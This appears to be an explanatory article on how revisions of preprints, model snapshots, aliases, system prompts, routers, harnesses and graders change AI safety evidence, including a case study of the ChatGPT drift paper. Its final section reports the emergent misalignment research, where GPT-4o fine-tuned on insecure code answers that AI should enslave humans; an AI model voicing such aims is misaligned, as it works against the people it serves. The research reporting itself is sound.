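# How changing papers, models and benchmarks affect the evidence on AI safety

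## What are the versions that AI safety evidence depends on?

Evidence about the safety of an AI system consists largely of test results. A developer, a university group or a government institute gives a model a set of tasks, scores its answers and publishes the score. Others then repeat the result as a claim such as "model M refuses 98% of harmful requests". To check this claim, a reader needs to know which text reports the figure, which version of the model the testers ran, which requests they sent, what software sent them, and what rule they used to count refusals. Any of these can change while people keep repeating the same claim. To rely on it today, the reader also needs to know whether the system now available to users is still the one that was tested.

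Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, shows how much safety results can depend on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. The company sent the model harmful requests and measured the share of responses that did not help with the harm. The share was 94.67% through the API, the interface that other companies' programs use, without a system prompt. It was 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, with a system prompt. Both runs used the same weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

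Fable 5.1's failure rate was 5.33% through the API and 0.47% on claude.ai, a factor of about eleven. The ranking of models also changes between the two. Fable 5.1 scored lower than Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5 through the API (94.67% against 96.34%) but higher on claude.ai (99.53% against 98.54%). Neither figure quite describes the product, because Anthropic ran these tests without the real-time monitoring it adds in production, and the claude.ai run used a near-final version of the system prompt.

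### The text

Much AI safety research first appears as a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review. Most of these preprints are on arXiv, a free online server. Its moderators check that a submission fits its subject area and is of at least some interest to researchers, but they do not peer-review it.

Every arXiv paper has one permanent identifier. When the authors replace the text, the identifier stays the same and arXiv adds a new paper version. The first text is v1, the second is v2, and so on. Each version has its own date, and all of them remain available.

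*Preprint Déjà Vu* (Ginsparg, 2017) explains that keeping every dated version of an arXiv paper solves two problems caused by letting authors update a submission under its old identifier. First, material added later could appear to date from the original submission, which matters in a field where researchers use arXiv dates to settle who found something first. Second, when authors corrected or removed a passage, other papers' references to it pointed to something no longer there.

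Suppose v1 of a paper reports a refusal rate of 98%, and v2 corrects a scoring error and reports 91%. A reader can open both versions and compare them. But a link without a version number leads to the newest version, so someone who follows one from an old reference to the 98% figure will find 91% instead.

The two texts under one identifier can also differ by far more than a number. arXiv's *Submission Version Availability* allows the title and author list to change between versions, and a version may be a condensed edition or a translation. If authors split a long paper, one of the shorter parts takes over the old identifier. For repeated attempts at a famous proof, the content may change entirely. A withdrawal adds a version that gives the reason but no text, and the earlier versions stay readable. The identifier therefore refers to a series of texts, and the version number is needed to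 identify one of them.

### The model

Training changes a model's weights step by step, and developers save versions of the model along the way, called checkpoints. Most checkpoints never leave the company, though some go to testers. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and it gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Eventually the developer chooses a checkpoint it intends to release, called the release candidate, and releases it if the final tests reveal no problem that stops the launch.

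A snapshot is a fixed state of a model that people can call by name and call again later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for programmers, snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version of the model". Anthropic also uses the word for states from the middle of training, and says its published results come from the final snapshot unless it notes otherwise.

An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. The format of a name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two, and it describes the resulting confusion as common.

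The model behind some aliases changes often. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists releases or updates of `chat-latest`, which follows the model in ChatGPT, on May 5, May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026. In the first three entries, the name referred to ChatGPT's "Instant" model, but by August it referred to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers. Google changes the model behind its "latest" names with every release, after giving two weeks' notice by email, and the replacement may be stable, preview or experimental.

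Software that calls an alias inherits these changes. In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) scanned 200 open-source programs that use language models and found that 72 (36%) named a model at least once without specifying a fixed version. If a test program does this, two runs a month apart may measure different models under the same name.

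A fixed snapshot keeps a model's weights the same, but other parts of the system also affect the answers users get. Besides the system prompt, these include filters that screen requests and answers, a router that assigns each request to a model, and settings that control how the model picks its words. Anthropic commits to not changing the weights behind a model's name, but it warns customers that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. In March 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 handled image inputs and told customers that some results might improve, but it kept the same model name.

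These layers can matter more than the difference between one model and the next. In Anthropic's simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout the conversation in 60% of cases through the bare API and 94% on claude.ai. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 7 percentage points, but the ranges do not overlap.

Because of routing, the model that answers may not be the one the tester requested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, describes classifiers that detect cybersecurity topics and hand the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from deeplearning.ai, reports that outside evaluators encountered the same mechanism on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks. Fable 5 refused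 about 35% of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The switch was recorded in a separate log entry and not in the response, so anyone who read only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The evaluators compared Fable 5 with its rivals twice, once on the tasks it had finished alone and once on the mix of its own work and Opus 4.8's.

Outsiders can only send text to a closed system and receive text from it. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) see no reliable way to separate the behaviour of the language model in such a system from the behaviour of everything around it. They call this the credit assignment problem. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, a researcher can run the model alone.

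Testing the bare model and testing the whole product are both reasonable, but they answer different questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests run without the company's system-level safeguards, to find out whether the model's own behaviour was good enough. That is sensible if the worry is that someone will get past the filters. A parent who wants to know what a teenager will meet in the app needs a test of the whole product. Problems arise when people use a result from one setting to answer the other question, or keep citing an old figure after the product changes. A further problem, which specialists call the chain of custody, is whether an outsider can verify that the model in the report is the model on the server.

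### The test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Anthropic's collection of harmful requests works like a private benchmark. It covers 16 policy areas and seven languages, and the company tests successive models on it. Benchmarks are only relatively fixed, because developers revise their tasks too.

The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks, supplies any tools it may use and collects its answers. It also sets how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets, details that summaries rarely mention. Sometimes the harness includes a second model. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user, following a persona and tactics that the company's policy experts wrote. A different Claude model in that role might press harder or give up sooner, which could change the tested model's score.

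The evidence also depends on the grader, which is the program, person or second model that decides whether an answer counts as correct or harmful. A score such as 98% depends in good part on how strict the grader is. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user asked for an injection dose, and Fable 5.1 declined to name one but then described how to make an injection safer. Some people would call that a refusal with sound harm-reduction advice. Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively to see more kinds of possible failure, and it flagged many responses for procedural detail even though they actively discouraged drug use. A more lenient grader would have given the same transcripts a higher score.

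Developers publish most of these details, if they publish them, in a system card, which is a report on a model's tests and safeguards that usually comes out with the model. The cards for the largest models run to hundreds of pages. System cards are the closest thing to a full account of what a company tested, but the company writes them and, for Fable 5.1, ran most of the tests itself.

System cards also compare new models with old ones, but the old models or the evaluations may have changed since the earlier cards. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Anthropic attributes differences from its own earlier cards to "routine evaluation updates". So the September card's score for Opus 5 may differ from the one in Opus 5's own card even if both are correct.

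### Repeating and correcting a result

People use the word "replication" for two different activities. One is re-running the experiment with the same model snapshot, tasks, harness and grader to check whether the reported number was right. The other is testing the same claim on another model to see whether it holds more widely. If model M refused 98% of requests and its successor refuses 90%, the first result stands, but the claim is narrower than some readers assumed. If a re-run on M itself gives 90%, either the original figure is wrong or something in the set-up has changed unnoticed.

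A re-run may not reproduce the score exactly, because models generate text partly at random. The score also varies with which requests are chosen. For a score of p on n independent requests, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.98 and n = 1,000, the margin is about 0.9 percentage points, so chance could explain a second result of 97.5% but not one of 90%, which is far outside the margin.

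Many published comparisons change more than just the model. For example, a group might test the newest model on an updated set of tasks with a stricter grader, get a different score, and report that the earlier finding did or did not hold up. Readers can't tell from the score which of the three changes mattered.

When a result turns out to be wrong, it matters a great deal whether the correction is visible. The GPT-6 Astra card opens with a dated change log. In the entry for September 22, 2026, OpenAI says it revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, after finding that it had misconfigured the earlier runs. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic admitted on June 25 that it had described a grading change for the BenchCAD benchmark that had not yet been applied to the published runs. The error was in the description of how Anthropic had obtained the scores, and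 the scores themselves did not change. Earlier, a day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from Claude Opus 4.6.

These errors are embarrassing, but a reader who relied on the first text can learn what happened from the log. A log still provides less than arXiv, which keeps earlier versions available. OpenAI's entry on HealthBench, for example, does not repeat the old values.

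A silent update is a change to a deployed system's behaviour that the provider makes without public notice tying it to a named version and a date. Michaelov and colleagues point out that OpenAI has not always announced changes to ChatGPT, at least in the past. Other changes are partly disclosed. OpenAI dates its updates to `chat-latest`, but the entries name no fixed snapshot that a tester could go back to. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described its safeguards against use of the model for frontier AI development in the system card, but users could not tell when a safeguard had affected an answer. Within days, Anthropic replaced these invisible safeguards with a visible switch to an Opus model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the company's apology, which called the invisible version "the wrong tradeoff".

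Anthropic could correct the BenchCAD description because it still had the runs, and OpenAI could redo HealthBench because it still had the model. Outsiders often lose that option because companies retire models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates, after which customers can no longer call a model. On June 2, 2026, for example, the company told developers that it would remove three image models from the API on December 1. Michaelov and colleagues write that research on a closed model expires along with the model. Every version of the paper stays on arXiv, and its authors can still fix arithmetic errors or re-grade saved transcripts. But if a critic suspects that the harness garbled the requests, nobody outside the company can send them again, so the 98% stays in the literature and no independent group can confirm or refute it.

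## Why is so much AI safety research published as preprints and web posts?

In most sciences, researchers send a finished paper to a journal, and it counts as published once other specialists have reviewed it and the journal has accepted it. In machine learning, the most respected outlets are yearly conferences, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, whose reviewers read full papers and accept roughly 20 to 30% of them. Researchers often put their papers on arXiv without waiting for the conference, and other groups may cite them within weeks.

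arXiv opened in 1991 so that physicists could share results without waiting for journals. AI researchers have even more reason to avoid the wait. Formal review can take 6 to 18 months, and Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in a few months, so a study of one model can easily emerge from review when users have moved to the next. *Preprinting in AI Ethics*, an article in Communications of the ACM, points to another attraction: a preprint gives young researchers something to put in job and grant applications. A paper on arXiv can even bring prestige by itself. Grove, in *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, quotes a commentator, Richardson, who thinks arXiv is "arguably displacing" journals and conferences in that role in computer science and AI.

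AI companies write some of the field's most cited papers without planning to submit them for peer review. Alibaba's report on its Qwen2.5 models is a preprint with more than 11,000 citations. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model circulated for months and led to dozens of follow-up preprints before Nature published it in September 2025.

### Forums and company websites

Alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, also relies heavily on web posts. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected the field's writing up to that year and found 707 arXiv papers and 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site that dates from 2018. They also gathered about 28,000 posts from LessWrong, a larger community forum, but used those only as a baseline. Output on arXiv and the Alignment Forum rose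 from fewer than 20 items a year in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. Theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv.

The figure of 707 is too low because Kirchner and colleagues' collection included few arXiv papers from after 2019. When they used a trained classifier to search arXiv's AI section, they found that the number of alignment papers there was growing as fast as the number of posts on the forum. They say researchers use so many outlets because they want to publish quickly, but that this scatters the literature and makes it hard for newcomers to navigate.

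Turning a post into a paper also takes work. One author spent perhaps 20 hours writing a post and then logged 89 hours converting it for arXiv, though some of that time went into extra text, figures and citations that improved it. When another submitted a forum analysis of how a small neural network learns, arXiv rejected it for being a blog post, and later rejected a properly typeset version without explanation.

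Research organisations also publish on their own websites. The 2022 collection includes 479 items from the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, and 10 from a blog by DeepMind's safety team. AI companies now publish system cards and research posts on their sites.

Safety research has since become a visible part of the main conferences. In a 2026 count, a language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had accepted since 2019 as safety papers, based on their titles and abstracts. The number rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS.

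The count omits workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, which its compilers consider a large part of safety work. It includes 657 papers on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), but only 55 on tests for dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception, and 9 on control (using a model safely even if it works against its operators). The compilers assigned each paper only one topic, so these figures may be somewhat low. Developers rely on tests for dangerous capabilities when they decide whether to release a model, but conference reviewers still seem to see little of that work.

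### What each channel preserves

The main channels differ a good deal in how easily a reader can find the version of a text that someone cited. OpenReview, in the second row below, is the website where the large machine learning conferences review papers.

| Channel | Old versions | Marking of edits | Lasting identifier | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Public | A number and date for each replacement | Yes | Moderation only |
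| OpenReview | Public if the conference allows it | Revision dates, if public | A fixed page for each submission | Yes, often with public reviews |
| Alignment Forum and LessWrong | Stored by the site, not always visible to readers | Mostly up to the author | A web address | Comments after posting |
| Company web pages | Usually overwritten | Up to the company; some pages have a change log | A web address, which the company can change | Seldom before publication |

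arXiv is the best archive of the four and OpenReview has the most outside review. Many machine learning papers are on both, which helps, but the texts can differ. The compilers of the 2026 count could not retrieve the full text of 45 ICML papers because the titles had changed significantly between submission and the final version.

arXiv's identifier also has a limitation. According to arXiv's help page *Availability of submissions*, the server assigns the identifier only when it announces a paper, and it cannot back-date one. While moderators hold a paper, other researchers have no arXiv number to cite. A forum post has an address as soon as it goes up, but its author can later rewrite the text at that address.

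### The dispute over peer review

Defenders of preprints argue that open criticism can be faster and more thorough than formal review. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* describes a 2023 preprint that reported a room-temperature superconductor, which would have been a huge advance. Other teams tried to replicate it, and within a couple of weeks further preprints seemed to have refuted it. Within days of DeepSeek posting its R1 paper, several groups were trying to reproduce the results. A conference paper typically gets two or three reviews, often written in two or three weeks, and reviewers rarely repeat the experiments.

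Some safety researchers also consider peer review a weak signal of quality. They argue that many good researchers in AI safety skip review because they think it is a waste of time, so the lack of review is little reason to doubt a paper, unlike in many other fields, where the best researchers all submit to journals.

As an invented example, suppose every paper is submitted for review, and 90% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones pass. An unsound paper is then seven times as likely as a sound one not to have passed review (70% against 10%). Now suppose half of the sound papers are no longer submitted, but all the unsound ones still are. Only 45% of sound papers then pass and 55% don't, so the ratio falls from 7 to about 1.3. Passing review also becomes weaker evidence that a paper is sound, because sound papers are now only 1.5 times as likely as unsound ones to pass, down from three times.

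This is a good argument against using review as a label of quality, but review may still improve papers, for example by making authors add a missing comparison or tone down an abstract. The substitutes for review also have problems. One AI researcher who holds this view puts somewhat more trust in a paper from a reputable industry laboratory, but in safety research the laboratory is often reporting on its own product.

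*Preprinting in AI Ethics* raises the related worry that readers of preprints have little to judge them by except the author's name. It retells a story from 1886, when the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected a paper that was missing its author's name, then accepted it on learning that the eminent physicist Lord Rayleigh had written it.

One argument against preprints is that few of them attract critics. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* judges that the "vast majority are likely not vetted in any meaningful sense". It gives no count, but the judgement is plausible, since the success stories all involve famous results. Even a famous preprint can do damage before critics respond. In 2023, major news outlets covered a preprint which claimed that ChatGPT had become much worse over time. The original preprint is still online, although other researchers pointed out that ChatGPT's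 coding results improved once they removed the extra text it had begun to put around its code.

Preprints also cite other preprints, which can make an untested claim look well supported. Suppose paper A reports that a new training method improves reasoning. Papers B, C, D and E build on it, and paper F cites those four and treats the improvement as settled. A reader of F sees four supporting papers, but nobody outside A's group has tested the claim. This may have happened with methods that train a model on its own internal signals instead of an outside reward. Later work found that performance under these methods tends to rise at first and then fall below the starting point, so a team that measured early would have reported a gain and missed the later decline.

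Defenders of preprints can reply that the correction also came in preprints, probably sooner than it would have in journals. This kind of correction works when outsiders can repeat the experiment with public code and standard benchmarks. But claims that depend on private data or undisclosed training details, as many safety results on closed models do, can circulate for a long time without a serious challenge. Ordinary peer review would help only partly, because reviewers can ask for clearer methods and more modest conclusions but can't run an unreleased checkpoint either. For such results, access to the model matters more than whether the work appears in a journal or as a preprint.

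### Guidelines, a new journal and stricter rules

*Preprinting in AI Ethics* suggests best practices for AI ethics, where computer scientists who preprint by habit work alongside philosophers and social scientists who mostly don't. The suggestions are non-binding and meant to start a discussion. The paper describes one possible compromise, in which researchers use preprints where speed matters and send other work to journals. It also suggests that researchers teach journalists how to tell solid findings from uncertain ones.

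A group of alignment researchers has been setting up the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal for work that conferences serve badly. It plans to pay reviewers and publish their names. The reviewers of each accepted paper would write a short guide explaining who should read the paper, what it contributes and what its weaknesses are. Software would flag checkable errors, suggest reviewers and compare their comments with the paper. The editors hope eventually to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month.

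The journal would start mainly with theoretical work and has no plans yet to publish replications of experiments. One of its organisers sees a strong argument for replication in general but thinks it matters less in machine learning than in the physical sciences. At first, then, the journal would do little to check test results on particular models, where independent replication would be especially useful.

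arXiv, meanwhile, has tightened its rules. In a notice of October 31, 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025), it announced that review articles and position papers in computer science "must now be accepted at a journal or a conference" and pass peer review before arXiv will consider them. The Decoder reports that authors must supply proof of acceptance, and that arXiv considered many of the submitted reviews little more than annotated bibliographies. Gault (2026) writes that arXiv "stopped accepting" both types of paper, which is too strong, since it still takes them after review.

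This rule doesn't apply to ordinary research papers. But surveys and position papers are common in AI governance and in the more conceptual parts of alignment, and the rule requires them to be reviewed before they are posted, when the usual order is the reverse. Authors who don't want to wait will probably use forums or their own websites, which keep a poorer record of changes.

arXiv added further restrictions in 2026. In January, it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had previously been enough. In May, it announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) describes the threshold as "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. Since October 1, each submitter may send in at most two new papers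 a calendar month and have at most three active at once. arXiv also limits revisions to one a week after version 5, which should barely affect anyone correcting an error.

arXiv introduced the October limit because of the volume of submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that good papers can wait days or weeks because a small share of authors submit many poor ones. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now lets how much time its volunteer moderators have determine how much science enters the record. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools.

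Sources disagree about how much of the growth comes from AI research. Gault reports that computer science submissions grew sixfold in two years, while Avasthi gives a similar figure for arXiv's AI category alone. Contaldi (2026), who had an AI agent do most of the analysis and write the first draft, found much slower growth. Papers listed in the AI category rose by 40.5% in the first nine months of 2025 and 42.7% in the same months of 2026, roughly doubling over the two years. Computer science as a whole grew by about 65% over the same period. The figures may differ because Contaldi includes papers whose main category is not AI. The sudden acceleration in 2026 came mostly from outside computer science, above all from mathematics, where September submissions doubled in a year.

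arXiv's limit on submissions per author has not reduced the total. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October, more than in September. Contaldi's analysis of mathematics suggests a reason. About two-thirds of the growth in that field came from more people writing papers, which a limit per person does little to prevent.

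Moderators can hold papers back until they have time to look at them, but readers have no such control. If the number of papers doubles while the number of careful readers stays the same, each paper gets half the attention. Conferences only partly solve this problem, because their reviewers use AI too. Contaldi cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews at a major machine learning conference in late 2025 were written entirely by AI.

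## How much do papers and company safety reports change after publication?

A new version of a preprint may fix a typo, add a year of experiments or take back the main claim. arXiv numbers each version, so it is easy to count how often authors revise, but finding out what they changed requires comparing the texts.

### How often authors revise

*Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-print Versions* (Klein, Farb and colleagues, 2016) found that about 35% of the roughly 1.1 million papers then on arXiv had more than one version. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied 141,961 computer science preprints first posted between 2008 and 2017. Authors had never updated 60.5% of those that later appeared in a journal or at a conference, and 73.0% of those that didn't.

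The newest count of revised papers comes from *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), a study of writing style. It covers 1,985 papers on language processing from January to September 2026 whose arXiv comments named one of the field's main conferences or its journal. Of these, 819 (41%) had at least two versions.

| Papers | Share with two or more versions |
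|---|---|
| All of arXiv (Klein and colleagues) | About 35% |
| arXiv papers matched to a journal article (Klein and colleagues) | 58% |
| Computer science preprints, later published (Lin and colleagues) | 39.5% |
| Computer science preprints, not published (Lin and colleagues) | 27.0% |
| Language-processing papers of 2026 that name a conference or journal (Zamaraeva and colleagues) | 41% |

Publication explains part of the spread. In both of the older studies, authors revised published papers more often than unpublished ones. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because repeated revision improves a paper's chances of acceptance and many authors upload the accepted text afterwards. The 2026 sample is heavily weighted towards accepted papers, since a typical comment reads "Accepted to ACL 2026".

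Papers also gain versions as they age. Lin and colleagues downloaded their data in July 2019, when their youngest papers were a year and a half old. The 2026 papers were all less than a year old, and some had been online for only weeks, so the 41% figure for them will probably rise. Fields differ too, and physics and mathematics dominated arXiv at the time of the 35% figure.

The 60.5% figure needs some caution. Lin and colleagues left out papers published under a new title, which may well have changed more than most. They also say they excluded papers with no updated version on arXiv after publication. That is hard to reconcile with a majority having no update at all, unless many of those papers first appeared on arXiv after publication.

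None of these counts covers AI safety papers alone. The 2026 sample is the closest in subject and date, so two in five is a reasonable guess for a recent safety paper submitted to a conference. The older figure of 27% may be a better guess for preprints that authors never submit anywhere.

Only about 1% of the computer science preprints had more than five versions. But a count of versions doesn't distinguish minor corrections from changed conclusions, and it includes withdrawals. Changes in length give a first hint of what authors do when they revise. In the 793 papers whose first and latest texts Zamaraeva and colleagues could extract, the median length rose from 6,750 words to 7,572. Fixing typos wouldn't add that many words, so many of these authors must have added material.

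### Comparing preprints with published articles

To find out whether commercial publishers improve the papers they sell, Klein and colleagues compared the titles, abstracts and main texts of 12,202 journal articles with those of their arXiv preprints. They used five measures of similarity, each running from 0 (completely different) to 1 (effectively identical).

The first score is based on edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. For texts of lengths L₁ and L₂ and an edit distance d, the score is (L₁ + L₂ − d) / (L₁ + L₂). The second, cosine similarity, compares how often each word occurs. The software drops very common words, cuts the others down to their stems and counts them. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the counts of word i in the two texts, the score is Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

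By these measures, the papers had changed little. For the main text, 80% of papers scored above 0.9 on cosine similarity. On the edit measure, 34% scored above 0.9 and another 51% scored between 0.8 and 0.9.

These figures compare the published article with the latest preprint, which may already include changes that reviewers asked for. Klein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with first versions. The number of main texts scoring above 0.9 on the edit measure fell by 43%, from about a third of papers to about a fifth. On cosine similarity the drop was only 2%. They conclude that even first versions differ little from the published articles. The edit measure suggests that authors rewrote a fair amount after the first version, though with much the same vocabulary.

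The sample is also narrow. In the extended edition of the paper, Klein, Farb and colleagues (2018) report that 7,143 of the articles came from a single journal, Physics Letters B. They also add biology preprints, which showed more copyediting but led to the same overall conclusion. Machine learning conferences are not among the leading sources in either set.

The measures are a bigger problem for readers who want to know whether a safety result still stands, because reversing a finding may barely change the score. Suppose a paper of 50,000 characters reports that a safeguard "did reduce harmful answers", and the next version reports that it "did not reduce harmful answers". That edit inserts four characters, so the edit score is 1 − 4/100,004, or about 0.99996. Cosine similarity may not change at all, because the software usually drops "not" as a common word. It also ignores word order, so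 "model A is safer than model B" and "model B is safer than model A" get a perfect score. Correcting a refusal rate from 98% to 91% changes only one character. Klein and colleagues also ignored images, so their scores would not reflect a redrawn chart.

The opposite error is also possible. A paper with a rewritten introduction and three new experiments will get a low score even if every original finding holds. These measures are sensible for judging the value of publishers' editing, which was the purpose of the study, but someone has to read both versions to find out whether a claim survived.

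### The ChatGPT drift paper

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the Stanford and UC Berkeley preprint behind the news stories about ChatGPT's decline, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The first version, from July, covered four kinds of task. Its abstract, which Hugging Face's page for the paper still shows, puts GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers at 97.6% in March and 2.4% in June. In the third version, from October 31, 2023, the figures are 84.0% and 51.1%.

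Chen and colleagues tested the same snapshots in both versions of the paper but changed the test. In the first version, they asked about 500 numbers, all of them prime. On such a test, a model that cannot tell primes from composites scores 100% if it always answers "prime" and 0% if it always answers "composite".

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the original test had used only prime numbers, and they tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, GPT-4 had been bad at the task all along and had only changed its default answer.

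The third version of the paper has 500 composite numbers as well as the 500 primes. It also breaks down the right and wrong answers, which makes it possible to work out the score on each half:

| Numbers in the test | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The figures from the first version are still in the top row. They were accurate, but they measured something less interesting than readers assumed. Chen and colleagues accordingly changed the abstract's description of the March model from "very good at identifying prime numbers" to "reasonable at identifying prime vs. composite numbers".

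The middle row is a problem for the critics, however, because a model that gets 70% of composites right isn't just answering "prime" every time. The two groups probably got different results because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes, both above 30, to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March model could apparently spot the easy ones. On a test of only primes and hard composites, it would have scored close to 50%, so even the corrected 84% depends a good deal on which numbers were tested.

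GPT-4's behavior did change between March and June. When prompted to think step by step, the March model wrote out its reasoning, with answers averaging 638 characters, while the June model mostly gave just the answer, averaging 4 characters. Without that instruction, the March model scored only 59.6% and the June model 51.0%, so most of the March model's lead came from the written steps.

Narayanan and Kapoor call this a change in behaviour (what a model does with a given prompt) and see no evidence of a loss of capability (what it can do with the right prompt). They also doubt that the steps were genuine, since the model would list the divisors to try and then give the result without doing the divisions. But Chen and colleagues checked eight examples by hand and judged the logic mostly sound. The jump from 59.6% to 84.0% suggests that the steps helped, though perhaps only on the easy numbers.

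The coding result changed even more. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, and critics complained that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. Chen and colleagues checked this in the later version. With the extra text around the code removed, the share that passed rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" was revised after publication, but the direction of its most safety-relevant result stayed the same. The first version's abstract described GPT-4 as less willing to answer sensitive questions in June 2023 than in March. In the third version, GPT-4 directly answers 21% of 100 such questions in March and 5% in June. With a popular jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards, the share falls from 78% to 31%. GPT-3.5 became slightly more willing to answer the questions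 without the jailbreak, going from 2% to 8%.

Both abstracts end with nearly the same conclusion, that the behaviour of one service can change substantially in a short time, and the critics accept it. Software that compared the closing sentences would detect almost no difference. The third version still contains an inconsistency, giving GPT-4's June response rate on an opinion survey as 23.4% in one chart and 22.1% in another.

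The first figures circulated for three months before the revised ones appeared. In July, Fortune (2023) reported the fall from 97.6% to 2.4% and added its own error by describing the figures as repeated answers about a single number, 17077. Zou was more careful and told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was "very difficult to say" whether the models were getting better or worse overall. The Harvard Data Science Review published the paper the following March (Price, 2024).

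### The emergent misalignment paper

In another well-known case, the text changed a great deal but the main claim held. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues released a preprint about fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

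The work appeared in the proceedings of ICML 2025. In January 2026, Nature published a further article by the team under a new title, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). It briefly restates the earlier findings, and most of it covers new experiments.

The central result has not changed. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Betley and colleagues also still report no similar effect from training a model on secure code, training it to comply with harmful requests, or training it on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for a class. They take this as a sign that the intention a model infers from the examples matters as well as their content.

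The abstract of the Nature article gives a rate of "as many as 50% of cases". That figure comes from a newer model, GPT-4.1, and is not a correction of the 20% reported for GPT-4o, which is unchanged.

The new experiments broaden the claim and test explanations for it. Betley and colleagues produced a similar effect by training GPT-4o on number sequences from a model told to be evil. They also found misalignment after fine-tuning a base model, which had not had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. This counts against the popular idea that the effect comes from instruction and safety training. When they tracked an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family during fine-tuning, its misalignment kept growing alongside its coding skill, so stopping early looks unlikely to prevent misalignment.

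Other teams have also found the effect. Betley and colleagues credit "other researchers" with showing it on new kinds of training data and cite four papers, but Betley and the senior author, Owain Evans, are co-authors of two of them. The other two come from separate teams. Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips, and measured misalignment rates of up to 40%. The models came from three open-weight families, and some were very small. Wang and colleagues found the effect with many kinds of incorrect advice, including in a version of OpenAI's o3-mini without safety training.

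The strength of emergent misalignment is still disputed, especially for open-weight models. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which accompanied Turner and colleagues' paper, noted that a Qwen model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 4–5% of the time in the original work and 6% in the replication. The commenter suspects that the high rates depend on choosing test questions that resemble the training data.

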